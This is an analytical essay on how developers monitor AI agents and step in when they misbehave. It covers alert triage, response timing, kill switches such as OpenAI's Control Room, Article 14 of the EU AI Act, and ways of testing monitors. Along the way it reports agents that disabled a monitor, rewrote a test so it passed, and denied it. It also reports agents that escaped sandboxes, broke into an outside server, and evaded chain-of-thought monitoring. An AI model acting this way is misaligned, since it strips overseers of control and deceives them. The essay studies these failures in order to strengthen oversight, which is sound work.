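The systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also put probes first, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes as a practical part of safety systems already in use. Three developers have now chosen this order, which is some evidence that it saves enough computing to be worthwhile.

But the other two systems target misuse by people, which calls for a different response than misbehavior by an agent acting on its own. Software can refuse a request for help with a weapon without calling anyone, but when an agent has broken out of a test environment, someone usually has to find out what it did and repair the damage.

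The case for using a probe as the first check also depends on the alternatives. *Rogue AI agents: is surface-level monitoring enough?* argues that finding a readable signal inside a model does not show that using it improves safety more than a simpler check on behaviour. A company could test this by comparing the probe with a simple rule for tool calls, with both set to raise the same number of flags. If both catch the same problems, the company has little reason to use the probe.

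Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's internal system call in different people. Claude Code calls in the user after its automated check has blocked several actions. The user knows what the task was, but may know much less than a security team about how an agent can cause harm.

### Which alerts to answer first

Severity levels set how quickly people should respond. At OpenAI, only alerts at the highest level, P0, page the security team immediately, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

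Whether to page someone should depend on how much harm waiting would cause. Suppose a night-time page costs $500 more than a review the next morning. If an agent may be leaking customer data and waiting would add $50,000 of damage, the page is worth sending when the probability of a leak is above 1 in 100. If an agent may habitually exaggerate its test results and waiting would add only $1,000 of damage, the probability has to be above 1 in 2. Habitual exaggeration could be very serious in the long run, but the review can usually wait until morning.

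Some cases are hard to classify. In one incident, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra removed a misalignment monitor while moving code. It also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked, the agent denied removing the monitor. OpenAI did not rate the incident P0, and no automatic control stopped the run. Losing a monitor may cause no immediate harm, but it can hide later harm, which is a good reason to treat it as urgent. OpenAI has since updated the system that reviews Codex actions so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring.

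Putting urgent alerts first delays the others only slightly if few alerts are urgent. The company's two people on duty get 4.5 alerts an hour from a shared queue, and each alert takes about 45 minutes on average to resolve, including the wait. If a tenth of the alerts were urgent and someone always dropped a less urgent case to take them, urgent alerts would take about 20 minutes, nearly all of it review time, and the others would take about 3 minutes longer than before. If every alert were marked urgent, the average would return to about 45 minutes.

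### Duplicates and separate queues

Grouping duplicate alerts saves more time than reordering them. Suppose a faulty training environment causes 60 of the company's 109 alerts one day. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 20 hours. If the software detects that they involve the same environment, rule and kind of action, it can present them as one case with a count of 60, leaving people 50 cases to review that day.

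Grouping alerts can hide a case that only looks like the others. If one of the 60 agents had really broken out, a person who opened five of the alerts at random would have only an 8% chance of finding it. The software should show the most severe alert in a group first and split off any alert with an unusual feature, such as a successful outside connection. It also shouldn't close later alerts automatically just because a person dismissed the group once.

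Grouping can also reveal a problem that is too small to notice in a single session. If 30 agents each make one odd request to the same server, a reviewer might dismiss each request on its own but investigate the group. NDTV Profit reported that alignment reviewers at OpenAI compare reports across cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns.

OpenAI also uses different investigators for urgent and research cases. Security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping an isolated environment or entering a system without permission. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate security risk. For example, this keeps a slow study of dishonest reporting from delaying the response to a break-in.

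Research cases still need deadlines and someone responsible for them, because some affect whether a run should continue, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes. A pattern that can safely wait overnight could still ruin a run if nobody reads the research queue for a month. If the pattern starts to involve real systems, the case should move to the urgent queue.

### Models that check related models

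Critics of staged screening worry that related models may share blind spots. In March, OpenAI was using one of its models to monitor agents it had also built. Models from one developer often have similar training, so the monitor might accept the same bad excuse for breaking a rule as the agent did. If the models had learned to scheme, the monitor might even deliberately fail to report the agent.

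Suppose the invented company's language model never recognises 20% of the serious problems that the probe flags, and catches 90% of the rest. Then only 6.8 serious problems a day reach people, slightly fewer than with the strict probe alone. A second language model with the same blind spot would also miss the 1.9 a day that the first never recognises.

Screening stages are less likely to miss the same problems if they use different kinds of evidence. Activation probes do not depend on a language model's judgement, and network logs record a connection however an agent justifies it. A company can also screen with an older model or one from another developer, although a less capable model may miss more.

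OpenAI uses both probes and logs, but the order of its layers limits how much they help. The system compares a case with the logs only after earlier layers have flagged it. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so any problem the reviewing model misses there never reaches the later layers.

The reviewing model and the investigating agent both read the monitored agent's reasoning, so both will detect less if that reasoning becomes less informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts.

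A few simple log rules, such as the one for outside connections, could run alongside the other layers and alert people directly, even if the reviewing model found nothing wrong. Each such rule adds its own false alerts, so these rules suit only events that almost never have an innocent cause.

### Who decides which cases people see

At the invented company, people review 109 of the million daily sessions and software dismisses the other 999,891. Similarly, OpenAI's investigating agents examine an agent's full transcript and decide whether a case needs human intervention, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This supports the objection that the automated investigator makes the real decision, at least for the cases it closes. Even when it alerts someone, that person may rely on its account of what happened.

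Defenders of using investigators can reply that nobody could read a million sessions, and that a simple threshold also decides which cases people see. An investigator can at least write a report that a person can check, while a probe score comes with no explanation. I find this a convincing argument for using investigators, but the cases they dismiss still need to be checked.

Checking dismissed sessions takes a lot of reviewers' time. The company's language model dismisses about 9,900 flagged sessions a day, and about one of them contains a real problem. Reading a random 100 of these every day would nearly double the reviewers' work but would find a real problem only about once in 104 days. Reading the sessions that came closest to triggering an alert would probably find more. People also give the model instructions in advance on which actions count as unauthorised and how much doubt justifies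 an alert. Those instructions affect every session, so they deserve at least as much scrutiny as any single alert.

NDTV Profit reports that the version of OpenAI's monitoring system for some external uses of its most capable models does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, and that its design takes account of privacy requirements and technical limits. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Where the product supports it, the software can also pause the conversation and give the user information to review. The person alerted may therefore be the one who gave the agent the task, with no access to OpenAI's logs and little experience of judging whether an agent has misbehaved.

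## How operators intervene, and whether they are in time

An alert can reach the right person and still come too late. The response to a problem has four stages. Detection lasts from the start of the problem to the alert. Acknowledgement lasts until someone begins to look at the alert, decision until that person chooses an action, and effect until the action has worked. Intervention is in time only if

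detection + acknowledgement + decision + effect < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the start of the problem to the point when it is too late to prevent the damage. The lead time is the part of this time that remains after detection, and the other three stages must all fit within it.

Suppose an agent starts gathering a customer database into one file, which it will send to a stranger 40 minutes later. A monitor raises an alert after 10 minutes, which gives the operator a lead time of 30 minutes. If the operator needs 5 minutes to open the alert, 20 to decide and 1 to cut the agent's connection, the response takes 26 minutes and stops the leak with 4 minutes to spare. If the monitor ran only every half hour and raised the alert after 30 minutes, the same response would be 16 minutes late.

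Damage often builds up gradually, so an alert can come early enough to prevent some of it but too late to prevent the rest. During Tuesday's incident at the garden shop, Dana was able to cancel two refunds, but the bank had already processed the others. Anyone who claims that a monitor gives early warning should therefore say which harm the warning comes early enough to prevent.

### The incident of 20 September 2026

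In the September breach at OpenAI, an agent in a training run reached the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. A person acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes, but the run continued. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report.

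| Stage | Time taken | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | up to 15 min | 15 min |
| Acknowledgement | 3 min | 18 min |
| Decision and effect | about 150 min | 168 min |

Almost nine tenths of the delay came after a person had seen the alert. Instant detection would have saved 15 minutes at most.

Press reports differ on what failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) blamed a kill switch in its headline, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* described the switch as having "completely failed". This suggests that someone used the switch and it didn't work. OpenAI's own wording, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, is narrower. The run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion over whether anyone should have stopped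 it.

The accounts also differ slightly on timing. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* puts the alert at about 12 minutes and counts the two and a half hours from the alert instead of the acknowledgement. By those figures, the whole response took 162 minutes instead of 168, and the decision still took by far the longest.

The automatic stop may have slowed the manual one, because a reviewer who expects software to stop every serious case could assume that a run still going is not serious. Doan reported in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack, a workplace messaging service. An acknowledgement shows that someone has seen the message, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for stopping the run.

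The response was too late to prevent the first contact with the chatbot, because the alert came afterwards. Doan counted at least 20 questions to the chatbot, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The same response could have been early enough to prevent a slower and worse harm. In OpenAI's simulation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, which The Tribune reported, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in, so a response two and a half hours after the alert would still have left more than a day.

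### From closer watching to a full stop

Operators can do much less than end a run, and a milder action is easier to take quickly because a mistake costs less.

| Intervention | What it preserves | Cost of a mistake | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | The whole run | Reviewers' time and some computing | Return to normal monitoring |
| Removing a tool | Work that does not need the tool | Tasks that need it fail or wait | Give the tool back |
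| Pause | The exact state of the run | Idle time | Resume from the same point |
| Isolation | Work that needs no outside connection | Tasks that need outside systems fail | Restore the connections |
| Return to a checkpoint | Training up to the checkpoint | The training since then | Reload the later state, if someone saved it |
| Stop | Logs and saved checkpoints | All unsaved work, or the whole run if the team abandons it | Start again |

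Operators might watch a system more closely by reading more of an agent's transcripts or lowering the alert threshold for one run. This prevents nothing on its own, so it suits weak warning signs that appear long before any harm would occur.

Dana removed a tool, and the agent went on answering mail. But an agent may look for another way to do the same thing, as OpenAI's coding agent did in March after it got an "Access is denied" error. An operator who removes a tool should therefore also watch the agent more closely for a while.

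A pause preserves an AI system's state, but conditions outside it keep changing. An agent that resumes after six hours may act on outdated prices or instructions. Other automated systems can also keep working as if nothing had stopped. OpenAI described an outage that began when a protective mechanism paused part of the scheduling of its computers. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and when the pause ended, all the changes ran at once. Several of the engines that run its models went out of service together, and the disruption lasted about 30 minutes. Before resuming a system, an operator should check what has accumulated during the pause.

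Isolation cuts the agent's outside connections but leaves it running, so people can still observe what it tries to do. During training, isolation may also cause the agent to fail tasks it could otherwise have done, and the agent will learn from those failures unless engineers leave them out of the reward.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, good or bad. It does not undo what the model has already done, such as sending an email or damaging another company's server. The bad behaviour may also return if training resumes with the same tasks and rewards that produced it. The team should save the current state before going back, so that it can study that state and restore it if the decision was a mistake.

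A full stop can do harm, even though it seems the safest choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and other machines, points out that an immediate stop is hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The robot may first have to put the load down. Stopping a software agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another could also leave some customers in neither.

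The case for milder steps also rests on the harm that mistaken halts do. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues propose software that limits misbehaving agents at four levels of severity. One part checks that events happen in the right order, for example that a manager approves a bank transfer within 60 seconds. If the record of an event arrives too late, the software may miss a violation, but it is designed not to halt legitimate work by mistake. They prefer this because, they argue, a mistaken halt is often the more harmful error. That may be true of a late approval for a routine payment, but it is much less convincing for an agent that can empty an account in one transfer, because a single miss could do more damage than years of needless halts.

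Pausing a training run can also give the operator time to decide whether to abandon it. That decision may take days, but if the operator pauses the run first, only the pause has to happen within the lead time.

### The 11-day pause

OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Tribune, the training pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. That would mean it began on 20 September, the day of the incident, although OpenAI did not announce the wider pause until 25 September.

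One agent's misbehaviour stopped many runs because they relied on the same protection. In its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so other runs that depended on it were no longer known to be safe, even if their agents had done nothing wrong.

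If the eleven-day pause left 10,000 chips idle and each cost $2 an hour, the total would be about $5.3 million, or $53 million with 100,000 chips. These figures are invented, and a company could give some of the chips other work in the meantime. OpenAI also gave up the affected model, even though the reward in that run had already penalised the behaviour. TechSpot reported that OpenAI planned a new run with further alignment improvements.

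A wide pause can also delay safety work, since researchers need to run advanced models to study them. This problem arose in August, when OpenAI paused many research jobs until it could move them to better protected computers. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

A faster response on 20 September would probably not have prevented most of these consequences. The agent would have lost access about two and a half hours sooner, but OpenAI would still have had to close the gap in the restrictions. The company also had to fix the problem that made the stop fail.

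OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware reported that a spokesperson gave the news site Axios a looser version, saying training would resume once the company was confident it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place. The first version is better for an operator because somebody can check whether the red-teaming has happened, but not whether a company is confident. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, told Doan that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and turn training back on. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control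 Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to AI models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment or an evaluation. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case.
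2. The job's software asks Control Room for a unique job ID.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and generates the output only if it may.
5. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the job ID. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

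According to CIOL, a researcher can also order a stop, which applies to every model and engine working under the same job ID. When a job runs many agents at once, nobody has to find and stop each one.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research jobs are too varied to rely on. Different teams write them and change them often, and a bug in one job could disable its own stop function. There are far fewer inference engines, and they work in much the same way as one another.

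A job can continue to make progress for up to 35 seconds after the stop order. Jobs send so many requests that the system stores recent permissions for a short time, and an engine may act on a stored permission after the order has gone out. If a job runs 1,000 agents and each uses a tool every five seconds, they could use tools 7,000 times before the stop takes effect. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

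If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests until it works again, which engineers call failing closed. An agent or an intruder therefore can't keep a job running by disabling the service. However, a fault in Control Room can halt research on many models at once, including jobs in which nothing is wrong. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI was using this arrangement for research on its frontier models and expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

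Control Room cuts off the model's output, but other parts of the job, such as a file-copying program the agent has already started, may continue. The control also works only if all requests pass through engines that check for permission. OpenAI says it constantly looks for engines that skip the check. As CIOL notes, the company has published no independent test of the system, and no count of how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

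In September, Control Room would have helped only if someone or something had ordered the run to stop. If that order had come at acknowledgement, the run could have ended about 19 minutes after the breach, but if it had still come after two and a half hours of confusion, the run would have ended hardly any sooner than it did.

### Who decides

Operators can divide the decision to stop a run between people and machines in three simple ways. In the first, the run continues unless a person stops it. In the second, the run pauses unless a person clears the alert in time. In the third, a machine stops the run and a person decides whether to restart it.

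OpenAI adopted a version of the second in August 2026. Help Net Security reports that when an alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning runs and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

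The August rule probably applied on 20 September. If the 30 minutes began with the alert, the run should have paused within 45 minutes of the breach, about two hours before it did. As reported, the rule relied on people to carry out the pause, so the default could fail in the same way as a rule with no default. A software timer that paused the run after 30 minutes would have worked even while everyone was confused.

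The rules limit the time from alert to effect in different ways:

- If a person stops the run, it is acknowledgement + decision + effect, with no upper limit.
- If the run pauses by default, it is at most 30 minutes + effect.
- If a machine stops it, it is the effect alone.

The table tests them on two invented cases, assuming that software carries out the default pause and that every action takes effect within 35 seconds. The first case is a fast failure with a lead time of 10 minutes. The second is a false alert, where an hour's pause costs $20,000 in idle chips and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to see that nothing is wrong. The reviewer starts immediately during the day, but at night nobody looks for two hours.

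| Rule | Fast failure | False alert by day | False alert at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stops the run | In time only if the person is very quick | No lost time | No lost time |
| Pause unless cleared in 30 minutes | Too late, unless a person acts sooner | No lost time | 110 minutes, about $37,000 |
| A machine stops, a person restarts | In time | 20 minutes, about $7,000 | 140 minutes, about $47,000 |

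The 30-minute default doesn't help with a fast failure, but it does help with a slower one when nobody is available or the people available can't agree. For example, if the lead time is an hour and nobody looks for two hours, the default would prevent the harm, while a rule that waits for a person would not.

The default also changes what a reviewer has to establish. If a person has to stop the run, an unclear case continues until someone finds evidence of a problem, whereas a run that pauses by default stays paused until someone finds evidence that the case is harmless. Pausing by default is sensible if the possible harm is serious, but it gives a busy reviewer a reason to clear a doubtful alert just before the run would pause. Requiring the reviewer to write down why the alert is false would make that a little harder.

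A default pause also requires enough staff. Even if urgent alerts take 20 minutes on average, the simple queue model implies that about a fifth would take more than 30 minutes, and any false alerts among those would cause needless pauses. OpenAI applies the rule only to likely violations of critical boundaries, which keeps down the number of needless pauses.

The threshold for an automatic stop should usually be higher than for an alert, because a needless stop costs more than a needless review. Suppose that waiting for a person to review a real problem would add $500,000 of damage, and that a mistaken stop costs $20,000. Stopping at once is cheaper when the probability of a real problem is above 20,000 / 520,000, or about 1 in 26. With reviews at $50 each, an alert was worth raising when that probability was about 1 in 10,000. The same monitor could alert a person at the lower threshold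 and stop the run at the higher one.

Fast failures call for automatic stops, because no reviewer can reliably read a transcript, decide and act within a few minutes at three in the morning. Opponents object that a faulty monitor could repeatedly halt important work, and that staff who get tired of restarting the work will turn the automatic stops off. This is a good reason to measure false stops and to limit automatic stops to warning signs that rarely have an innocent cause.

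A company can set different rules for different kinds of activity. It could let a machine stop any job that makes an outside connection from an isolated environment, pause ambiguous security cases by default, and leave a pattern of exaggerated test results to a person. OpenAI's arrangement appears to be moving this way. According to CIOL, a monitor may just raise an alert or also instruct Control Room to stop the job, depending on the type and severity of the activity. The staff on duty on 20 September evidently didn't know which cases the machine would stop, and staff need to know this in advance.

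Someone also needs to be responsible for deciding whether to restart a run. If that person is the researcher waiting for its results, they may feel pressure to approve the restart without much scrutiny. Giving the decision to someone outside the project takes some time but removes that pressure.

### When a customer runs the model

The operator is easy to identify when a developer trains its own model, but once customers build products on the model, several parties share the operator's job. Suppose the garden shop's agent uses a model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's system may detect the problem and block the agent, but Dana has to find out what the agent has already done and put it right.

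OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, describes this division of work. The monitoring checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when it takes a consequential action, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting things. It runs alongside the agent without delaying each action, so a harmful action may be complete before an alert appears, and stopping the agent does not undo it.

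Whether the system can stop a conversation depends on how the customer's software sends its requests. Some methods keep the conversation's context on OpenAI's side, so the system can recognise later requests as part of the same conversation and block them. With other requests to the same interface, the system can send alerts but does not stop the conversation automatically. The system does not cover an alternative interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply there. A programmer at the shop may therefore have decided, perhaps unknowingly, whether anyone but Dana can stop the agent.

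When a conversation stops, the shop's software receives an error. OpenAI tells customers to send out no further actions for that conversation, not to retry automatically, to keep the records, and to show the available information to the user or the operator responsible for the task. That person should compare the agent's actions with the work it was supposed to do. Automatic retries are an easy mistake to make because many programs retry after any error, and here a retry would let the agent continue after a brief delay.

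A customer's own systems receive alerts only if the customer has set them up to do so. Each alert contains an identification number, which the software uses to look up the affected request. If a field shows the request as paused, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped. The alert may not give a reason, particularly if the customer's agreement prevents OpenAI from keeping their data. Dana would then have to work out the problem from the shop's own logs.

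A false alert is also harder for these customers to undo. The interface offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so the shop would have to start the task again. By contrast, OpenAI wrote that during its limited internal use of a model for long tasks, the monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could let the model continue after finding that the alarm was false. This makes a mistaken pause easy to reverse, but it leaves the final decision to the user, who most wants the task finished.

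### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting where people use it.

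The people overseeing the system must understand what it can and can't do, detect and deal with anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They also need the power to disregard or reverse a result, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, which matters when, for example, a robot is carrying a load.

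Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the operator in the legal sense therefore works for the bank, while the supplier has to make sure that person has the means to oversee the system.

Article 14 sets no maximum response time and does not choose between the three decision rules. It comes closest to choosing one for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This deliberately slows the decision, because a wrong match could lead the police to stop an innocent person.

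These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days before that date, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys.

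Article 14 will not cover an incident like the one on 20 September after either date, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems before they reach the market. It will probably not cover the garden shop's refund agent either, since answering customers' email is not on the list of high-risk uses.

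## How to test a monitoring system

Reviewers can use a record of alerts to count the false ones, but not the problems that raised no alert. Suppose reviewers at the company with a million agent sessions a day confirm nine real problems on Monday. Recall was 90% if the day's sessions contained ten problems and 1% if they contained 900, but the reviewers would have seen the same alerts in either case. OpenAI said in March 2026 that measuring its misses on real traffic would take more targeted tests and red-teaming, IT Brief Australia reported.

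A team can look for problems the monitoring system missed by replaying recorded incidents, planting test cases, auditing a random sample of the activity that raised no alert, or comparing the alerts with problems that people found in other ways.

### Replays and planted cases

In a replay, engineers run the current monitor over the stored record of an old incident and note whether and when it raises an alert. Replays are worth repeating after every change to the monitor. They can't measure its overall recall, because most teams have recorded few incidents, and only ones that somebody noticed.

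A planted case is a session that testers know to be bad because they created it. Testers mix planted cases with ordinary sessions and count how many of the planted ones the monitor flags. If it flags 180 out of 200, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%.

That interval allows only for chance, and the choice of cases can matter much more. Suppose the monitor flagged 171 of 180 cases involving stolen passwords (95%) and 9 of 20 involving invented test results (45%). If the testers had planted 100 of each and the monitor had flagged them at the same rates, its overall recall would have been 70% instead of 90%. A single recall figure therefore means little without the figures for each type.

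Testers also need realistic cases. OpenAI uses auditor agents, which change a model's tasks and surroundings and adjust their next attempt based on how it responds. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect and contain those failures.

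A model may recognise such a test and change its behaviour. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although people usually worry that models will behave better when tested. The tests were still useful for comparing models. But newer models are better at spotting artificial details, so a set of planted cases gradually goes out of date.

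Engineers can also fit a monitor too closely to its test. According to Diario TI (2026), OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. The company acknowledged that part of the advantage came from optimising the monitor's instructions for Sol. A team that adjusts a monitor's instructions until it catches every planted case has the same problem, so the team should keep some cases that the people adjusting the monitor never see.

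### Auditing sessions that raised no alert

An audit looks for missed problems in real activity, so nobody has to guess in advance what they will look like. Suppose auditors read n random sessions that raised no alert. If a share m of all such sessions contained a problem, the chance of finding none would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that still gives at least a 5% chance of a clean sample is about

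m = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed problems.

If a sample of 3,000 sessions contains no problem, the upper bound on the rate of missed problems is 1 in 1,000, so the company's million daily sessions could still contain about 1,000 missed problems. With nine confirmed problems that day, recall could be anywhere from just under 1% to 100%.

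To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, the auditors would need to read 300,000 sessions without finding a problem. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or 12,500 eight-hour days. Even then, the monitor could be missing ten problems a day, which is the company's daily total. A random audit can show that a monitor isn't missing thousands of problems, but it can't realistically show that recall is high when problems are this rare.

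The bound also assumes that auditors recognise every problem they read. Hossain's volunteers stopped 76% of harmful requests with the best display. If auditors recognise only that share of problems, a sample of 3,000 in which they find no problems gives a bound of about 1 in 760. A language model can audit much larger samples, as with OpenAI's 5% random sample, but the count leaves out any problem the model fails to recognise.

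Auditors can learn more from the same number of sessions by concentrating on riskier activity. Suppose an agent can reach outside systems in 5% of unflagged sessions, and those sessions contain 80% of the missed problems. Problems are then 16 times as common in this group as in unflagged sessions overall. If the overall rate were 1 in 100,000, the rate in this group would be 1 in 6,250. Auditors could rule that out with about 19,000 clean sessions from the group, instead of 300,000 from all unflagged sessions.

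This saving depends on the 80% being right, so the auditors should still read some of the other sessions. They also have to weight what they find. Suppose they read one in ten of the 50,000 risky sessions and one in 1,000 of the other 950,000, about 5,950 in all. They find three problems in the risky group and one in the rest. The estimated total is

3 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,030

Nearly all of this estimate comes from one session. The 95% interval for the less risky group alone runs from about 25 to about 5,600 problems, so the sensible next step is to find out what that session had in common with others and read more sessions like it.

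Users' reactions can also help auditors choose what to read. OpenAI has used reasoning models to interpret subtle signs in a conversation that a model failed to help the user, even when the user hadn't realised anything was wrong. If conversations with such signs were twice as likely to contain a problem, auditors who read only those could read half as many and find the same number of problems. This works less well for an agent that runs for hours without a user present.

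### Problems that other people find

Staff, customers and outside security teams sometimes report problems. The share of these problems that the monitor had also flagged is an estimate of its recall and is easy to calculate.

Checking a monitor against staff reports usually overestimates its recall, the share of problems it catches, because people and monitors both tend to notice conspicuous problems. Suppose there were 50 problems in a month, half of them conspicuous. The monitor flagged all 25 conspicuous ones and 5 of the subtle ones, so its recall was 60%. Staff reported ten problems, all conspicuous. The monitor had flagged all ten, so the comparison gives a recall of 100%. The perfect match between OpenAI's coding monitor and its employees' reports in March could have arisen the same way.

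When the monitor flagged nothing, a report from outside may reveal a whole area of activity that nobody was monitoring, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

The break-in at Hugging Face began in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running without its misalignment monitors. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Harry Booth, who wrote that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was "not monitored by default". The monitors' recall on that test was therefore zero, however well they worked elsewhere.

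Mowshowitz pieced together a timeline from public reports, though the dates are partly a guess. The agents began trying to escape on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI discovered between 18 and 20 July that its own agents were responsible, nine to eleven days after they began trying to escape.

OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring system on the agents' recorded behaviour. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, the company believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach external services.

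The replay shows that the escape left signs a monitor can detect, with plenty of lead time. But the test favoured the monitors. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so its engineers knew what the misbehaviour looked like. The replay also began with the monitors switched on, although the original failure was that they were off. And the recorded agents had acted without these monitors; agents with information about them might have behaved differently. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

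A detection time means little without the false positive rate. A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings first, then have an outsider choose incidents the monitor's engineers had never studied and mix them with harmless sessions.

The replay ended with the alert, and people might not have acted on it within the 30 hours of lead time. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevented OpenAI from keeping staff on call around the clock for all its workloads. In October, only alerts from frontier training could notify staff at any hour. Notifications for other traffic were limited to working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic were turned off. The July incident began in an evaluation. If an evaluation triggered an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody saw it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours, more than twice the lead time in the replay. OpenAI was working on a safeguard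 that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would help a great deal when staff are away.

### What outside reviewers have added

The review by METR and Redwood Research found gaps that a replay could not have revealed. It estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the stronger models was covered, but CNA reported that this figure refers to traffic "eligible for monitoring", and a monitor may not read everything that is eligible. Diario TI reported that about 10% of the Codex traffic that the system should have monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system did not check the points at which agents condensed their earlier context. If 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible and a tenth of that went unread, the monitor read about 89% of the total.

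Giving a transcript directly to the monitor skips the software that is supposed to deliver it, so this kind of test can't find delivery failures. Testers should also run some planted cases as live jobs, using harmless tasks, and check that each one reaches the monitor. Adversarial testing can reveal failures that ordinary activity may never trigger, because reviewers deliberately look for ways around the monitoring so that the developer can block them.

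The review itself had limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Diario TI reported that METR originally said in its notice that OpenAI had fixed all the vulnerabilities, but corrected this on 29 October because one fix was still under way.

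METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A reader can't judge how much a redaction matters without a statement like this.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess, among other claims, whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developer's control. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that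 are only unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

### Drills for the people on duty

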